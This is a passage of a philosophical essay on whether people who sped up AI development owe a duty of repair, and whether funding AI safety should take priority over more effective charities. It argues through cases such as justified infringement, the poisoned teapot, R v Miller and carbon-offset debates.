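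Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, defends a version of the outcome standard. In his example, a factory owner pours waste into a river with no reason to think it harmful, and it later turns out to have done lasting damage. We can't blame the owner, because blame requires that he knew or should have known. But Miller thinks the owner now has to clean up the river or compensate the people who depend on it. Miller allows that the owner might escape this duty if the connection between the waste and the damage was very indirect, or if the factory brought large benefits to the wider community as well as to himself. Both exceptions could matter a great deal for AI, because any link between one person's work and a catastrophe would depend on many other people's decisions, and because defenders of speed expect AI to help cure diseases.

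The best-known case of justified infringement comes from Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*. A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard breaks a window to get into a locked cabin and stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Nearly everyone agrees that he was right to do it, and Feinberg thinks nearly everyone would also agree that he owes the owner for the damage. Feinberg explains this with Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which is acting against it, and violating a right, which is doing so wrongly. The hiker infringed the owner's property right without violating it. Feinberg argues that if the owner had had no right against him in those circumstances, the hiker might still have felt sympathy or made a gift, but he wouldn't have had a debt.

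Christie (2006) disagrees with Feinberg in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*. The case in his title is the one lawyers usually cite for Feinberg's view. During a storm, a steamship's crew kept it tied to a dock, replacing the ropes as they broke, and the ship battered the dock. In 1910 the Supreme Court of Minnesota held that the captain had acted properly but that the ship's owners had to pay $500 for the damage. Christie replies that the crew were saving property, and that neither law nor morality requires payment from someone who destroys property to save a life. Most people would still think a hiker with money in the bank was behaving badly if he left the owner to pay for the window. Christie's exemption also covers only damage to property, and a contributor to AI puts people's lives at risk. Feinberg's argument does extend to lives. He thinks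 that someone who can survive an attack only by blowing up a tank with an innocent child tied to the front may do so, but would then have a strong obligation to set things straight with her parents.

The analogy between the hiker and a contributor depends on who gains. The hiker saved himself at the owner's expense. A firefighter who breaks down a door to rescue the owners also damages their property, but hardly anyone would ask her to pay for it, because she did it for them. Dario Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a responsible company at the frontier raises standards across the industry. If its staff have lowered the risk of catastrophe for everyone in this way, even after allowing for any acceleration, they are more like the firefighter and have no added risk to repair. Someone who defends acceleration because it will bring cures sooner is more like the hiker. The cures would go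 mostly to people who are ill now or soon will be, while the risk falls on everyone, including healthy people and people not yet born. On Feinberg's view, that defence could be entirely correct and the contributor could still owe repair.

### Four contributors

An engineer who knew the danger and took the job for the money was at fault, but she may not owe repair. If an equally good engineer was waiting to replace her, she may have changed nothing. Kelly (2021), in *Redress and Reparations for Injurious Wrongs*, discusses a theory of private law on which a claim to redress arises from an injurious wrong, and the engineer may have done wrong without injuring anyone. A kinder colleague who happened to solve a hard problem, and so sped up AI, might owe a lot.

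We rarely know which of the two a given engineer resembles. In *Applying the contribution principle*, Barry (2005) asks what people should do when they accept that contributing to a harm makes them responsible for it, but are unsure whether, or how much, they contributed. He notes that courts handle such doubts with rules about who has to prove what, and how convincingly. A sensible rule here would make the burden of proof depend on how someone behaved. A person who risked other people's safety for a salary shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt, so we should presume that her work had some effect unless she can show otherwise.

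The second contributor joined the company to make it safer. Suppose she judged, on a fair reading of the evidence, that her work was three times as likely to lower the risk as to raise it by the same amount, but it raised the risk. She passes the fault standard. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, argues that people like her can still be responsible, because it is often right to risk an outcome that it would be wrong to choose. An everyday case supports him. A man borrows his neighbour's car without asking so he can drive an injured child to hospital, then skids on ice that no driver could have seen and damages the car. He did the right thing, for someone else's benefit, and drove carefully, but he should still pay for the damage because he took a known kind of risk with something that wasn't his.

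A third person could not have foreseen the effect. Around 2005, engineers who designed graphics chips for video games were making it possible to train neural networks cheaply, and so probably did more to bring AI forward than most people who have worked at OpenAI. If only outcomes mattered, they would owe an enormous debt, which is hard to believe. Miller's exception for very indirect connections might release them, but that seems to be the wrong explanation, because a founder's influence on AI may be just as indirect, running through investors, rivals and customers, and a founder who expected this has a much weaker excuse. The chip designers seem to be released because, as far as they could have known, they never risked anyone's safety. Miller's factory owner didn't either, but he put something harmful straight into other people's river, whereas the chips did no damage until other people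 chose to use them in a new way.

The last case is a safety researcher whose method sped up commercial products, as happened with RLHF. In 2017 the method had little commercial value and endangered nobody on its own. Miller makes a similar point about carbon emissions before the mid-1980s. He estimates that they would have warmed the world by no more than 1°C if emissions had stopped then, and says the worst damage will come from adding later emissions that people could have chosen to cut. He contrasts this with ten travellers who load their bags onto one hired camel. The first few bags do no harm, but everyone who loads a bag shares responsibility when the camel collapses, because anyone could predict that the other bags would follow.

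Someone working on RLHF in 2017 had little way of knowing who would use it or for what. By the time OpenAI was applying the method to GPT-3, a model it was already selling, the researchers could see both. They may still have been right to go ahead. If the research was a necessary first step, as Christiano argues, the justified-infringement standard applies. The researchers would then owe something for any danger they added, even though their work was justified, unless the safety benefits to the same people outweighed it.

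### What people could have known

Each of these verdicts depends partly on what a contributor could have foreseen at the time. Miller thinks ignorance about climate change stopped being innocent in about 1985, when the evidence linking emissions to warming had become overwhelming, though he notes that the main international scientific report was still cautious in 1990. Foreseeing harm from AI required knowing at least two things: that advanced systems could be catastrophic, and that a particular piece of work would bring them closer.

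The founders of OpenAI were already writing about the danger in 2015. They couldn't have known that progress would come through language models, but that only partly excuses them. Someone who stores leaking drums of solvent beside a village is at fault even without knowing which well the solvent will reach. The founders could have foreseen that a second well-funded laboratory, set up out of distrust of the first, might make both hurry. It was much less clear in 2015 that a junior researcher improving a game-playing agent would speed anything up.

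By 2019, what people could foresee about AI depended on where they worked. OpenAI hadn't yet published its largest language models or its results on scaling, so a graduate student who read only published papers had far less reason than an OpenAI employee to expect bigger models to keep improving. It would be unfair to judge the student by what the employee knew.

In 2022, the evidence was mixed on whether a better model would lead rivals to spend heavily. GPT-3 had been on sale for two years and they hadn't done so, so someone who worked on ChatGPT that summer could reasonably have expected the same again. But Anthropic was holding back its own chatbot, which shows that at least one company thought restraint was worth the sacrifice. An engineer who began her three years at a frontier company after ChatGPT's success can't say she had no idea that a better model would make rivals spend more.

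Ignorance is also a poor excuse when it results from an earlier failure to find out. A landlord who never has the boiler checked can't excuse a leak by saying he didn't know about it. At an AI company, the arguments about catastrophe were easy to find, often from the company's own leaders, and large share grants gave people a reason not to examine them closely. But an engineer who read the case for catastrophic risk carefully and found it weak has made at most an honest mistake. One who adopted the overhang argument because it let her keep working, and never asked whether it was true, is more like the landlord. Outsiders will find it very hard to tell these two engineers apart, and people are poor judges of which kind they are.

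### Does this punish people for caring?

These results are uncomfortable because the people with the least excuse are those who worried about AI early, wrote down their worries and tried to do something about them. An engineer at another company who never thought about the subject can plead ignorance. If foresight creates a duty of repair, people have a reason to avoid thinking about the dangers of their work. And since nobody will enforce this duty, conscientious people are also the most likely to fulfil it.

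The usual reply is that people can owe repair without deserving blame. Kelly (2010) argues in *Reparative Justice* that repair requires much less fault than punishment does. To justify punishing someone because she deserves it, we must show that she could have understood and acted on the moral reasons against what she did. To justify asking her to repair the harm, we need only show that it is better for her to bear the burden than for the victims or people who did nothing wrong to bear it. Kelly therefore thinks that "even blameless wrongdoers are not like bystanders." Members of a group that acts unjustly can owe repair for harms they didn't intend or foresee. What people owe also depends partly on luck. For example, a parent who leaves a baby in the bath to answer the telephone has done something much worse if the baby drowns.

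This answers the complaint about blame. It also removes some of the incentive to avoid thinking about the subject, because an engineer who ignored it can owe repair too. It doesn't fully cover the engineer who joined for the sake of safety, because Kelly still requires some faulty conduct, or at least participation in a group's wrong, and whether Anthropic or OpenAI has acted unjustly is part of the dispute. The reason that applies to the man who borrowed the car fits her case better. She knowingly took a risk with the safety of people who had no say in it, and if it went badly, she has a stronger duty to help than someone who took no risk.

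It would be unfair, though, to ask as much of her as of the engineer who wanted the money. *Distributing Responsibility* (Tadros 2020) describes a widespread view that the fairness of making someone pay compensation varies with her responsibility for the harm. If so, the duty comes in degrees, and good motives and careful inquiry reduce it without cancelling it. Premise (2) is too broad, because it implies that the designers of graphics chips owe repair. A more defensible version is that people owe repair if they made AI more dangerous on balance by speeding it up, and knew or should have known that they were taking that risk. Under this version, a founder who warned the public in 2015 and then helped start a race would owe something, even if starting the company had been a reasonable bet.

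## Averting a danger one created versus rescuing strangers

Suppose the former employee owes repair because she made AI more dangerous and should have known that she might. Under premise (4), this duty is also stricter than the general duty to help people. That could mean she must give up more to meet it than a bystander must give up to save a stranger. It could also mean that if she has a fixed amount to give, she must use it against the danger she created, even when it would save more people elsewhere. She and the doctor have each already set aside $10 million, so the difference between them could lie in the priority of the duty rather than the size of the sacrifice.

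### The poisoned teapot

The philosopher Jason Hanna's case Poisoner tests whether averting a danger one created takes priority over rescuing strangers. In the morning, a woman puts a lethal dose of poison in a teapot that a man drinks from every afternoon. He will die unless she warns him, but she has time only to warn him or to save two strangers who are drowning in a pond. Hanna's intuition is that she ought to warn the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the same verdict for a version with five people drowning.

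A passer-by who had poisoned nobody should save the larger number if she faced the same choice, so the poisoner's history seems to change what the poisoner ought to do. Ingmar Persson, who discussed such cases in his 2013 book *From Morality to the End of Reason*, calls this the self-other divide, meaning that people have more reason to prevent harm from their own actions than from any other source.

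If the woman stays silent, she is letting herself do harm, which means failing to stop her own earlier act from harming someone. She is allowing what she did this morning to become a killing, though her silence isn't itself a killing. Charlotte Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, thinks the intuition is the same whether she meant to kill him, was careless, or hid the poison there to keep it from a murderer, and even if she was blameless because someone else had mislabeled a jar. If so, a contributor who took a reasonable risk could have this kind of reason too.

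In another version, two people are about to drink the tea, and the woman can reach them in time only by driving over a stranger trapped on the road. Intuitively, she must let them drink it. Persson calls this the present-self focus, because it gives more weight to what a person does now than to what her past actions will cause.

*The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) had already described a similar case. An overworked surgeon carelessly gives five patients a chemical that destroys the lungs of some and the kidneys or heart of others. He could save all five by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. He will have killed five people if he refuses, but only one if he operates. Thomson thought he plainly must not operate, even if he had poisoned the five to inherit their money and had since repented. She then asked, "Why should the present tense matter so much?"

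### Two verdicts that are hard to explain together

Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome, mostly accept that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. On this view, pushing a boulder onto someone is worse than failing to stop one that is already rolling toward them. But it is unclear whether the poisoner's silence is more like pushing the boulder or failing to stop it.

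If staying silent counts as doing harm, she must warn the man, because nobody may kill one person to save two others. But then, when two people are about to drink, staying silent would mean killing two and driving on would mean killing one, so she should apparently drive on. If her silence counts as merely allowing harm, she clearly mustn't run anyone over, but then she has no reason to save the man with the teapot rather than the two people in the pond. Hanna thinks the difficulty is general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argues that promising explanations of either verdict tend to undermine the other.

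One response is to treat the poisoning and the silence as a single harmful act that lasts all day, and to add that people may be more strictly responsible for what they are doing now than for what they did this morning, because they control it more directly. Unruh objects that this distinction can't help someone choose between two dangers she has already set in motion.

Unruh prefers to say that the poisoner allows harm, but has a special obligation to the man she poisoned because she wronged him by putting him at risk. Ordinary debts work similarly. Someone who owes a neighbour $50 should repay him before giving the money to charity, but may not steal it from a third person to do so. On this view, the reason to stop one's own past act from doing harm is weaker than the reason not to do harm now, but stronger than the reason to prevent harm one had no part in. Unruh rejects a third category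 between doing and allowing harm, because its defenders would still have to say where between the two it lies, and why.

Hanna considered the explanation from special obligations but rejected it because of a case in which a woman has a condition that will make her violent in her sleep unless she buys an expensive drug. The same money would prevent much more harm if she gave it away. It seems she should buy the drug, even though she hasn't wronged anyone yet and so has no victim to repay. Unruh answers that people can also have obligations to those they will foreseeably wrong. Someone prone to drunk driving should book a taxi before she goes out, even if the fare is more than it would cost to save a life through an effective charity.

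The taxi case is very close to the contributor's choice, because both set a danger of one's own making against a charity that would save more lives. But it supports premise (4) less than it seems to. If the drinker doesn't book the taxi, she will drive drunk, which is a new act of endangering people. An engineer who is still speeding up AI may be in that position, and for her the equivalent of booking the taxi is to stop. The former employee has already stopped, so the teapot case is a better comparison for her.

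Fiona Woollard, reviewing Persson's book, also takes a middle position. She puts present actions first because they are what a person is deciding now, but she thinks people must make greater sacrifices to save someone they have put in danger. She reasons that the ordinary permission to let harm happen protects people from others' claims on their bodies and belongings, and that someone who is part of the threat has less ground to object to such claims. This is a good argument that the poisoner should save the man even if she ruins her clothes or misses her flight. It doesn't obviously show that she should save him instead of the two strangers, because either rescue might require the same sacrifice. Woollard's argument therefore supports the claim that contributors should give more than bystanders, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they should give to a different cause.

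Persson rejects both intuitions. He finds it mysterious that the present should have special importance, and calls it "repulsive moral self-indulgence" to care more about one's own violations of people's rights than about everyone else's. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they do in total, go further. They would have the woman save the two people in the pond, and also drive over one stranger to save two tea-drinkers. If they are right, premise (4) is false.

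The charge of self-indulgence is fair if she wants to save the man just to think of herself as someone who has never killed anybody. But the man, unlike the drowning strangers, can complain that he is in danger because of her. Unruh's explanation is the most convincing of these accounts because it relies on that complaint rather than on her clean record, though it is harder to apply when nobody can identify the victim.

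### The duty to put out one's own fire

English criminal law imposes a similar duty. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man squatting in a house fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room without doing anything about it. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. Although he had started the fire by accident, starting it gave him a duty to put it out or call for help.

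A passer-by who noticed the mattress through a window would have committed no crime by walking on. Greasley (2023), in *How Omissions Aren't Special*, explains that the law holds people responsible for failing to prevent harm only when they have a particular duty to act, such as a parent's duty to feed her child or a railway worker's duty to close the gate he is paid to close.

Greasley also compares two deaths from heroin. In *R v Kennedy*, Kennedy filled a syringe and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The court held that Kennedy hadn't killed him, because the man had freely chosen to inject. In *R v Evans*, a woman who had supplied heroin to her sister watched her dying through the night and called an ambulance too late. The court found her guilty of manslaughter because she had helped create the danger and so had a duty to get help. A supplier can therefore have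 a duty to help even when someone else freely chose to take the drug. This matters for contributors because their work usually endangers people only through choices that executives, customers or rival companies make later. An engineer accused of causing the harm can fairly reply that others decided to release the model, but that doesn't answer the claim that she should now help prevent it.

Both defendants could have met their duty with a telephone call, without leaving anybody else to die. The lack of a general legal duty to rescue also doesn't show that the moral duty is weak. Greasley points out that each of us fails to prevent limitless harms, including all those we could have prevented by giving more to charity. No court could try people for all of them. The cases are good evidence that creating a danger gives a person a special duty, but they don't show whether that duty outranks saving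 a larger number of strangers.

### What changes in the case of AI

Poisoner has one culprit, one known victim, a certain death and a warning that is sure to prevent it. The former employee's case has none of these features, and the intuition may not hold when all four are missing.

Unruh tests the effect of doubt with a case she calls Potential Poisoner. A woman can't remember whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea, while five strangers have definitely swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks the woman may let the five die and pour the tea away even if she is only 75% sure it contains arsenic. A single engineer's chance of having caused a catastrophe is far below 75%, though a catastrophe would kill many more people.

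Suppose there is one chance in a million that the woman poisoned a reservoir serving eight million people. Closing the reservoir saves eight lives on average, so she should probably do that before she rescues five strangers. But anyone else in her place should do the same, because eight is more than five. If the reservoir serves four million people, closing it saves four lives on average. Her possible role in creating the danger would then have to outweigh the one-life difference, and it is much less clear that it does. When a danger is remote and threatens many people, most of the reason to avert it is agent-neutral.

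Most of the danger from AI is also other people's doing. Suppose the former employee's $10 million would save 1,000 lives on average if she gave it to AI safety, and that she created a ten-thousandth of the danger. If we divide the lives saved in the same proportion, her own victims account for only a tenth of a life. Even if she gives them ten times the weight of strangers, her history adds the equivalent of only 0.9 lives to the 1,000. That could change her choice only if the two causes were otherwise almost exactly tied.

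Another way to count is to credit the former employee with all the risk she removes, until she has removed as much as she added. Suppose two factories each tip ten barrels of waste into a lake, and one later hauls ten barrels out. That factory has cleaned up its whole mess, even if some of the barrels came from the other one. Her debt could still be large. Christiano's guess about the harm from speeding up AI comes to at most about 150 deaths, on average, per minute of acceleration. This way of counting seems fairer, because she owes an amount of safety, and it makes no difference to anyone whose share of the danger she removes. It also implies that her special reason to reduce the risk ends once she has removed that amount.

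It is also unclear whether she can let herself do harm when thousands of others contributed. Unruh requires that an agent's behaviour could make a difference to the outcome, and that the same agent created the danger and later fails to avert it. Unruh thinks a single person presumably can't make a perceptible difference to the level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, whereas the countries that signed the Kyoto Protocol can. A city council that buys cheap railway switches and never replaces them lets itself do harm when a train runs out of control, but a campaign group that could have put pressure on the council only allows the harm. By these tests, OpenAI and Anthropic are clearer cases than most of their staff. But AI research differs from emissions in that one person's idea can sometimes move the whole field, so some researchers and founders would meet the conditions as individuals, though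 an engineer whose replacement would have done exactly the same work would not.

The strangers also differ in how far they are from the person who could help. *The nature and limits of the duty of rescue* (2020) treats rescue as a duty of justice that arises only when a rescuer and a victim physically encounter each other. On that view, the people in the pond have a strict claim on the woman, but a sick child in another country has no such claim on the former employee. If that is right, a duty of repair could outrank global aid more easily than it outranks a rescue. Anyone who accepts Singer's argument that distance makes no moral difference should reject this conclusion and treat the child abroad like the people in the pond.

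### How many strangers?

Intuitively, it seems the woman must warn the man even if she could save two or five strangers instead. This is hard to believe if she could save a thousand. The threshold must lie somewhere in between, but none of the philosophers who discuss the case offers a figure.

Unruh's Potential Poisoner case should provide a ratio, but she isn't consistent about how many people would drink the tea. She says the case is like the original, which has one victim, but then refers to five. At 75% confidence, the woman would be letting five strangers die to save an average of 0.75 people if there is one drinker, a ratio of nearly seven to one, or 3.75 people if there are five, a ratio of four to three.

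Christa Johnson explains that moderate deontologists think it is wrong to kill an innocent person to save five others, but permissible if it would save millions. If the reason to stop one's own past act from doing harm is weaker than the reason not to kill, it should take fewer strangers to outweigh it than it takes to justify killing. In *Non-Compensable Harms*, Karhu reaches a similar view about wrongdoers who could either compensate their victims or do more good elsewhere. He thinks the victims have some priority, though perhaps not an absolute one, and that other duties can outweigh it, especially when a victim is unjustly better off than the other people the wrongdoer could help. A typical person in a rich country is far better off than the people global aid would help, although an AI catastrophe would threaten both.

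A limit of ten strangers per victim would fit these cases, as would a limit of fifty. Whichever we choose, it may not hold for large numbers. Letting five strangers die to save one victim leaves four more people dead. At the same ratio, someone who saved a million of her own victims instead of five million strangers would leave four million more people dead, and it is very hard to accept that having endangered the million could justify that.

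Premise (4) therefore seems true within limits. If a donation to aid would save about as many people as the same donation to AI safety, or a few times as many, a contributor may have to choose safety even when a bystander should choose aid. If aid would save hundreds of times as many, she should choose aid despite her history. Estimates of what a safety grant achieves can easily differ by more than a factor of ten, so two contributors who agree about the duty may still disagree about where to give.

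### No repair by causing fresh harm

The case of the stranger trapped on the road shows that a duty to undo past harm doesn't permit new harm. Suppose the former employee considers going back to a frontier company for another three years to earn a second $10 million for safety research. If her work would again speed up AI and put people in danger, she can't justify it by her debt to the people she endangered before.

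Deontologists have a general principle to this effect. Robert Nozick held that there are limits on how we may treat others, whatever we are trying to achieve. According to *Consequentializing Constraints*, these limits apply even to someone trying to reduce how often she herself breaks them. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, bases such limits on the relation between a person and those she would wrong. The man on the road has a claim not to be run over, and what the driver owes to somebody else doesn't weaken it. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* (2021) defends the opposing view. But even on that view, going back to work would have to remove more danger than it added.

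A contributor to AI progress might reply that the people she would put at risk are the same people she would protect. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog post, describes a similar case in which three people are shut inside identical suitcases, one above a railway track and two on it. Pushing the upper suitcase off would kill the person inside and save the other two. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase, so pushing cuts each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three, and all three would want the suitcase pushed. Deontologists disagree about whether pushing it is permissible.

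If taking a job at a careful company lowered everyone's risk, it would be more like pushing the suitcase than driving over the stranger, and many people would think it justified. But the three people in the suitcases can work out the odds exactly. The former employee would have to guess how rivals would respond, and a large salary would give her a reason to guess in the job's favor. Earlier bets on a careful company haven't gone well. The driver also had no other way to reach the people with the teapot, whereas the former employee already has $10 million that she can give without speeding up AI.

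It is harder to say what people should do when they have already tried to repair one danger by creating another. In Hanna's Two Buttons case, a man set something in motion last week that was about to kill five people. Five minutes ago he pressed a button that will save them but kill someone else. He can now press a second button to cancel the first, which would spare that person but let the five die. Hanna expects deontologists to say that he must cancel it, since it would be odd to forbid him to start something but allow him to let it run. Unruh thinks deontologists could also say that the five are now safe and that he must not endanger them again.

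Anthropic's founders are in a somewhat similar position if they meant the company to reduce a danger they had added to at OpenAI. Some critics want them to shut it down. Even if founding the company was a mistake, closing it could be another if it now restrains its rivals or does safety work nobody else would do. If it has mainly sped up the AI race, closing it would not put anyone back in danger, so the founders would not have that reason to keep going.

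## What counts as repair when the harm may still be prevented

Under premise (3), contributors can meet a duty of repair by funding AI safety, even though most of the people they endangered have not yet been harmed and may never be. The closest debate that philosophers have worked out in detail is over whether someone who emits greenhouse gas should pay to remove the same amount from the air or give the money to a charity that does more good.

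### Carbon offsets and malaria

The philosopher John Broome's 2012 book *Climate Matters* defended offsetting, which means making up for a harm or risk one imposes by removing or preventing an equal amount. Broome separates duties of goodness, which are general duties to improve the world, from duties of justice, which a person owes to particular people. In his view, most emissions by people in rich countries are unjust because they harm others. Someone who offsets all her emissions adds no gas on balance, so he thinks she harms nobody and does no injustice. Broome argued that she should not send the money to a more effective charity instead, because she would then be treating some people unjustly in order to do more good for others. If he is right about carbon, the former employee might have to fund AI safety even when aid would do more good.

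Stefánsson's *Should I offset or should I do more good?* compares offsetting a lifetime's emissions with spending the same money on saving lives. An average American causes about 1,200 tonnes of emissions over a lifetime, and offsetting them at $5 a tonne costs about $6,000. Broome estimates that these emissions cause a total loss of between six months and seven years of life, spread over billions of people, so the offset saves at most seven life-years. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, put the cost of saving a life through the Malaria Consortium at $3,000 to $5,000. The same $6,000 would therefore save one or two lives, mostly of small children who would each gain more than 57 years. That is about ten times as many life-years as the offset saves on the figures most favorable to offsetting, and over a hundred times as many on Broome's lower estimate.

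The precise estimate might matter, though Stefánsson thinks it doesn't matter much. He also cites a study estimating that the lifetime emissions of 3.5 Americans cause one extra death by 2100. On that figure, the malaria charity saves only four to seven times as many lives as the offset. A duty of repair could perhaps outweigh a difference of that size, but it could hardly outweigh a hundredfold one.

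### Different victims

Stefánsson's main objection, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is that offsetting doesn't fulfil a duty of justice not to harm others with our emissions. He accepts for the sake of argument that we have this duty. Weather is so sensitive that a small change in the air can alter where and when storms form decades later. A Sunday drive might cause a flood in one country, while the trees the driver pays for prevent a heatwave in another. The flood victims have a complaint against her, and she has done nothing for them. Similarly, Stefánsson argues, someone who breaks Abel's window can't make up for it by fixing Beatrice's bike. If an offset repairs nothing, it is only a way of doing good, and giving to a malaria charity does more good.

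He allows an exception. Suppose the driver sees her neighbour about to drive the same route at the same speed in a similar car, and pays him to stay at home. If her payment prevents any harm, that harm may well be the one her own drive would have caused.

John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, also conclude that carbon offsets help the wrong people. They distinguish four things a man might do after dropping a brick over a woman's foot:

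- He catches the brick before it lands, which prevents the harm.
- He breaks her foot and pays her hospital bills, which compensates her.
- He breaks her foot and donates to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, which spares other people a similar injury.
- He breaks her foot and donates to UNICEF, which helps other people in a different way.

John and colleagues compare carbon offsetting to the donation for bricklayers and to the case of an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety in poor countries. They doubt that a resemblance between the two harms matters in itself. But they think people who have caused a certain kind of harm should show that they oppose it, which gives such people some reason to prefer the bricklayers' charity to UNICEF.

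If the former employee gave her $10 million to global aid, she would be like the man who donates to UNICEF. Premise (3) is true only if a safety grant is more like catching the brick.

### Changing who suffers and making someone's prospects worse

Barry and Cullity (2021) argued that some offsets cancel the risk a person imposes, and Stefánsson criticised both them and Broome. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity reply with the case of a lottery whose loser will suffer some harm. Everyone's number is in a bag, which somebody shakes just before the draw. If there are a hundred numbers, there is a 99% chance that the shake changes who loses, but it makes nobody more likely to lose. Barry and Cullity argue that shaking the bag therefore imposes no risk on anyone.

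They think careful carbon offsetting is similar. It changes who will suffer from the weather, but since nobody can tell in advance who will gain or lose, it needn't make any particular person's prospects worse. They contrast two people whose motor boats leak poison into a river. Meg runs a machine that takes the same amount of poison out of that river, so the people downstream face the same risk as before. Greg runs his machine in another river, and making the town there safer doesn't justify the danger he has added to the town downstream of his boat.

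John and colleagues reply with the case of a mercenary, Carolina, who fires into the air so that her bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws them her bulletproof vest. She can't tell who will pick it up, and the vest lowers each person's risk of death by as much as her bullets raised it. She clearly acted wrongly, even though nobody's prospects are worse.

That seems right, but it shows only that the vest doesn't excuse the shooting. Once the bullets are in the air, Carolina certainly ought to throw the vest. John and colleagues accept this kind of duty too, since they think someone who takes a needless flight may have to pay for an offset afterwards, even though the flight remains wrong. The former employee has already left her job, so she is asking what she should do now, not whether she may take it. The mercenary case supports acting to protect the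 people she put at risk.

### Who would benefit from a safety grant

Stefánsson's objection applies only when the people an offset protects are different from the people the original act endangers. With AI, they may be the same. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, her work endangers everyone, and everyone benefits from a lower risk. His exception, the neighbour who stays at home, would be close to the normal case.

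This can be true even if her money reduces a different danger from the one she increased. Suppose there are two independent ways in which AI could kill everyone, each with a 5% chance. A person's chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. Her work raises the first danger to 5.1%, and her grant lowers the second to 4.9%. The chance of survival is now 0.949 × 0.951, which is still 90.25% to two decimal places. If the first danger kills everyone, her grant will have saved nobody. But before anyone knows which danger is real, her grant has restored the chance of survival for each of the same people her work endangered.

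The match is less exact for smaller catastrophes. Suppose someone uses AI to design a virus that kills one person in twenty. A grant that stops one such outbreak won't save the victims of another, so the former employee has to rely on Barry and Cullity's point about prospects. Who gets the protection also matters. Research that stops models from helping to design viruses protects people everywhere, but a stockpile of masks in California does little for a farmer in Malawi. A contributor who paid for the masks would be in Greg's position, having endangered two populations and protected one.

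Maheshwari (2022), in *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good*, argues that offsetting can take priority even when it only partly succeeds. She distinguishes general duties not to harm from specific duties owed to particular people. If offsetting satisfies some of the specific duties, she thinks there is a stronger reason to offset than to support a more effective charity. A safety grant that protected most of the people a contributor had endangered would therefore have a good claim to priority over a gift to a malaria charity, which would do nothing about the risk to those people.

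Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for carbon. Barry and Cullity accept that trees usually absorb the gas some time after a driver emits it. But they assume the gas would otherwise stay in the air for about 1,000 years, so a delay of one year leaves only a thousandth of the harm. By their reckoning, this cuts Broome's six months of lost life to about four hours. Suppose instead that the extra danger from the former employee's work is spread evenly over the next two years. If her grant takes a year to have any effect, half of that danger will have passed by then. A contributor who plans to repair the damage by leaving money in her will may be too late.

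### What a safety grant can't repair

Some harm has already happened. Suppose the former employee scaled up a model, and a fraudster used it to write convincing messages from a pensioner's bank, then emptied his account. The fraudster owes him the money first, and perhaps the company owes him something too. The pensioner needs his savings back, and the former employee can't pay whatever share of that debt is hers by lowering the risk of a catastrophe, just as Hiroki, the man with the brick in John and colleagues' example, can't mend a broken foot by protecting bricklayers.

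A duty of justice is a duty to someone, which raises a different problem about people who don't exist yet. If AI killed everyone, billions of people would never be born. Longtermists count this as by far the greatest loss, but it is hard to see how she could owe a duty of justice to people who will never exist. Even if a catastrophe left survivors, her work might have changed when people met and had children, so some of the later victims would never have been born without it. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Stefánsson replies, in the case of climate change, that many of the people at risk are already alive, and the same reply can be made for AI. But this limits the argument. The value of a long future can't be part of what she in particular has to repair, since it gives the doctor as much reason to fund safety as it gives her.

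Safety work can also add to the danger, as RLHF may have done. Whether a contributor's grant counts as repair then depends on whether it removes more danger than it adds, and nobody can measure either amount well. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that the field no longer has a widely shared definition of alignment research under which such research is reliably good for the world. So contributors can't assume they have repaired anything just because the recipient calls its work safety, though this doesn't show that every grant is worthless.

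### Removing the danger or stopping others from adding to it

Barry and Cullity accept offsetting emissions by removing gas from the air, for instance by planting trees, but not by getting other people to emit less, for instance by giving them cleaner stoves. Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, explains the difference with a boater whose trip releases 100 units of poison into a river, enough to cause one cancer death on average. Barry and Cullity think the trip is acceptable if he extracts 100 units from the same river, but wrong if he instead pays his neighbour to cancel an equally dirty trip. Paying the neighbour leaves the river no worse than if the boater had stayed home and the neighbour had gone, but they still object because they compare the result with a river on which neither man had gone boating.

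Safety research is more like extraction because, if it works, it makes a model with the same abilities less dangerous, whoever built it. Slowing AI down is more like paying Ned because it works by getting other companies to do less. But slowing AI down can be the more exact remedy. If the former employee brought powerful AI forward by a week, a week's delay would give everyone back the time they lost, which a better way of training models would not do, so it would be strange to give her no credit for the delay.

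Berkey agrees that something is wrong with paying Ned, but explains it better: the boater is using Ned's bad plan to excuse his own trip cheaply. Suppose it costs $100 to extract 100 units and $50 to buy Ned off, and the river already contains 1,000 units. If the boater spends $100 on extraction, the river will end up with 1,100 units, because Ned also goes boating. If he spends $50 on Ned and $50 on extraction, it will have 1,050. Barry and Cullity's rule permits the first choice and forbids the second, even though the second costs the same and is safer for everyone downstream. Berkey argues instead that people should spend at least as much as removal would cost, on whatever combination of measures reduces the risk most.

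This is a sensible rule for repair too. The former employee could fund a campaign for slower AI development, but if it succeeded cheaply, she couldn't treat a large debt as settled. But nobody knows what it would cost to remove the danger through research, or whether any sum would be enough. Berkey thinks that if no machine could take the poison out, nobody would be entitled to go boating.

Barry and Cullity also don't count work that a person already had to do. If the people downstream hire the boater to extract 100 units, he can't use those same units to justify his trip. By the same reasoning, an engineer can't offset a year of speeding up AI with a year of safety work that her employer was paying her to do. If even the doctor has a duty to give his $10 million to AI safety, then the former employee would have had the same duty without ever working on AI, so she may need to do something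 beyond her donation before she has repaired anything.

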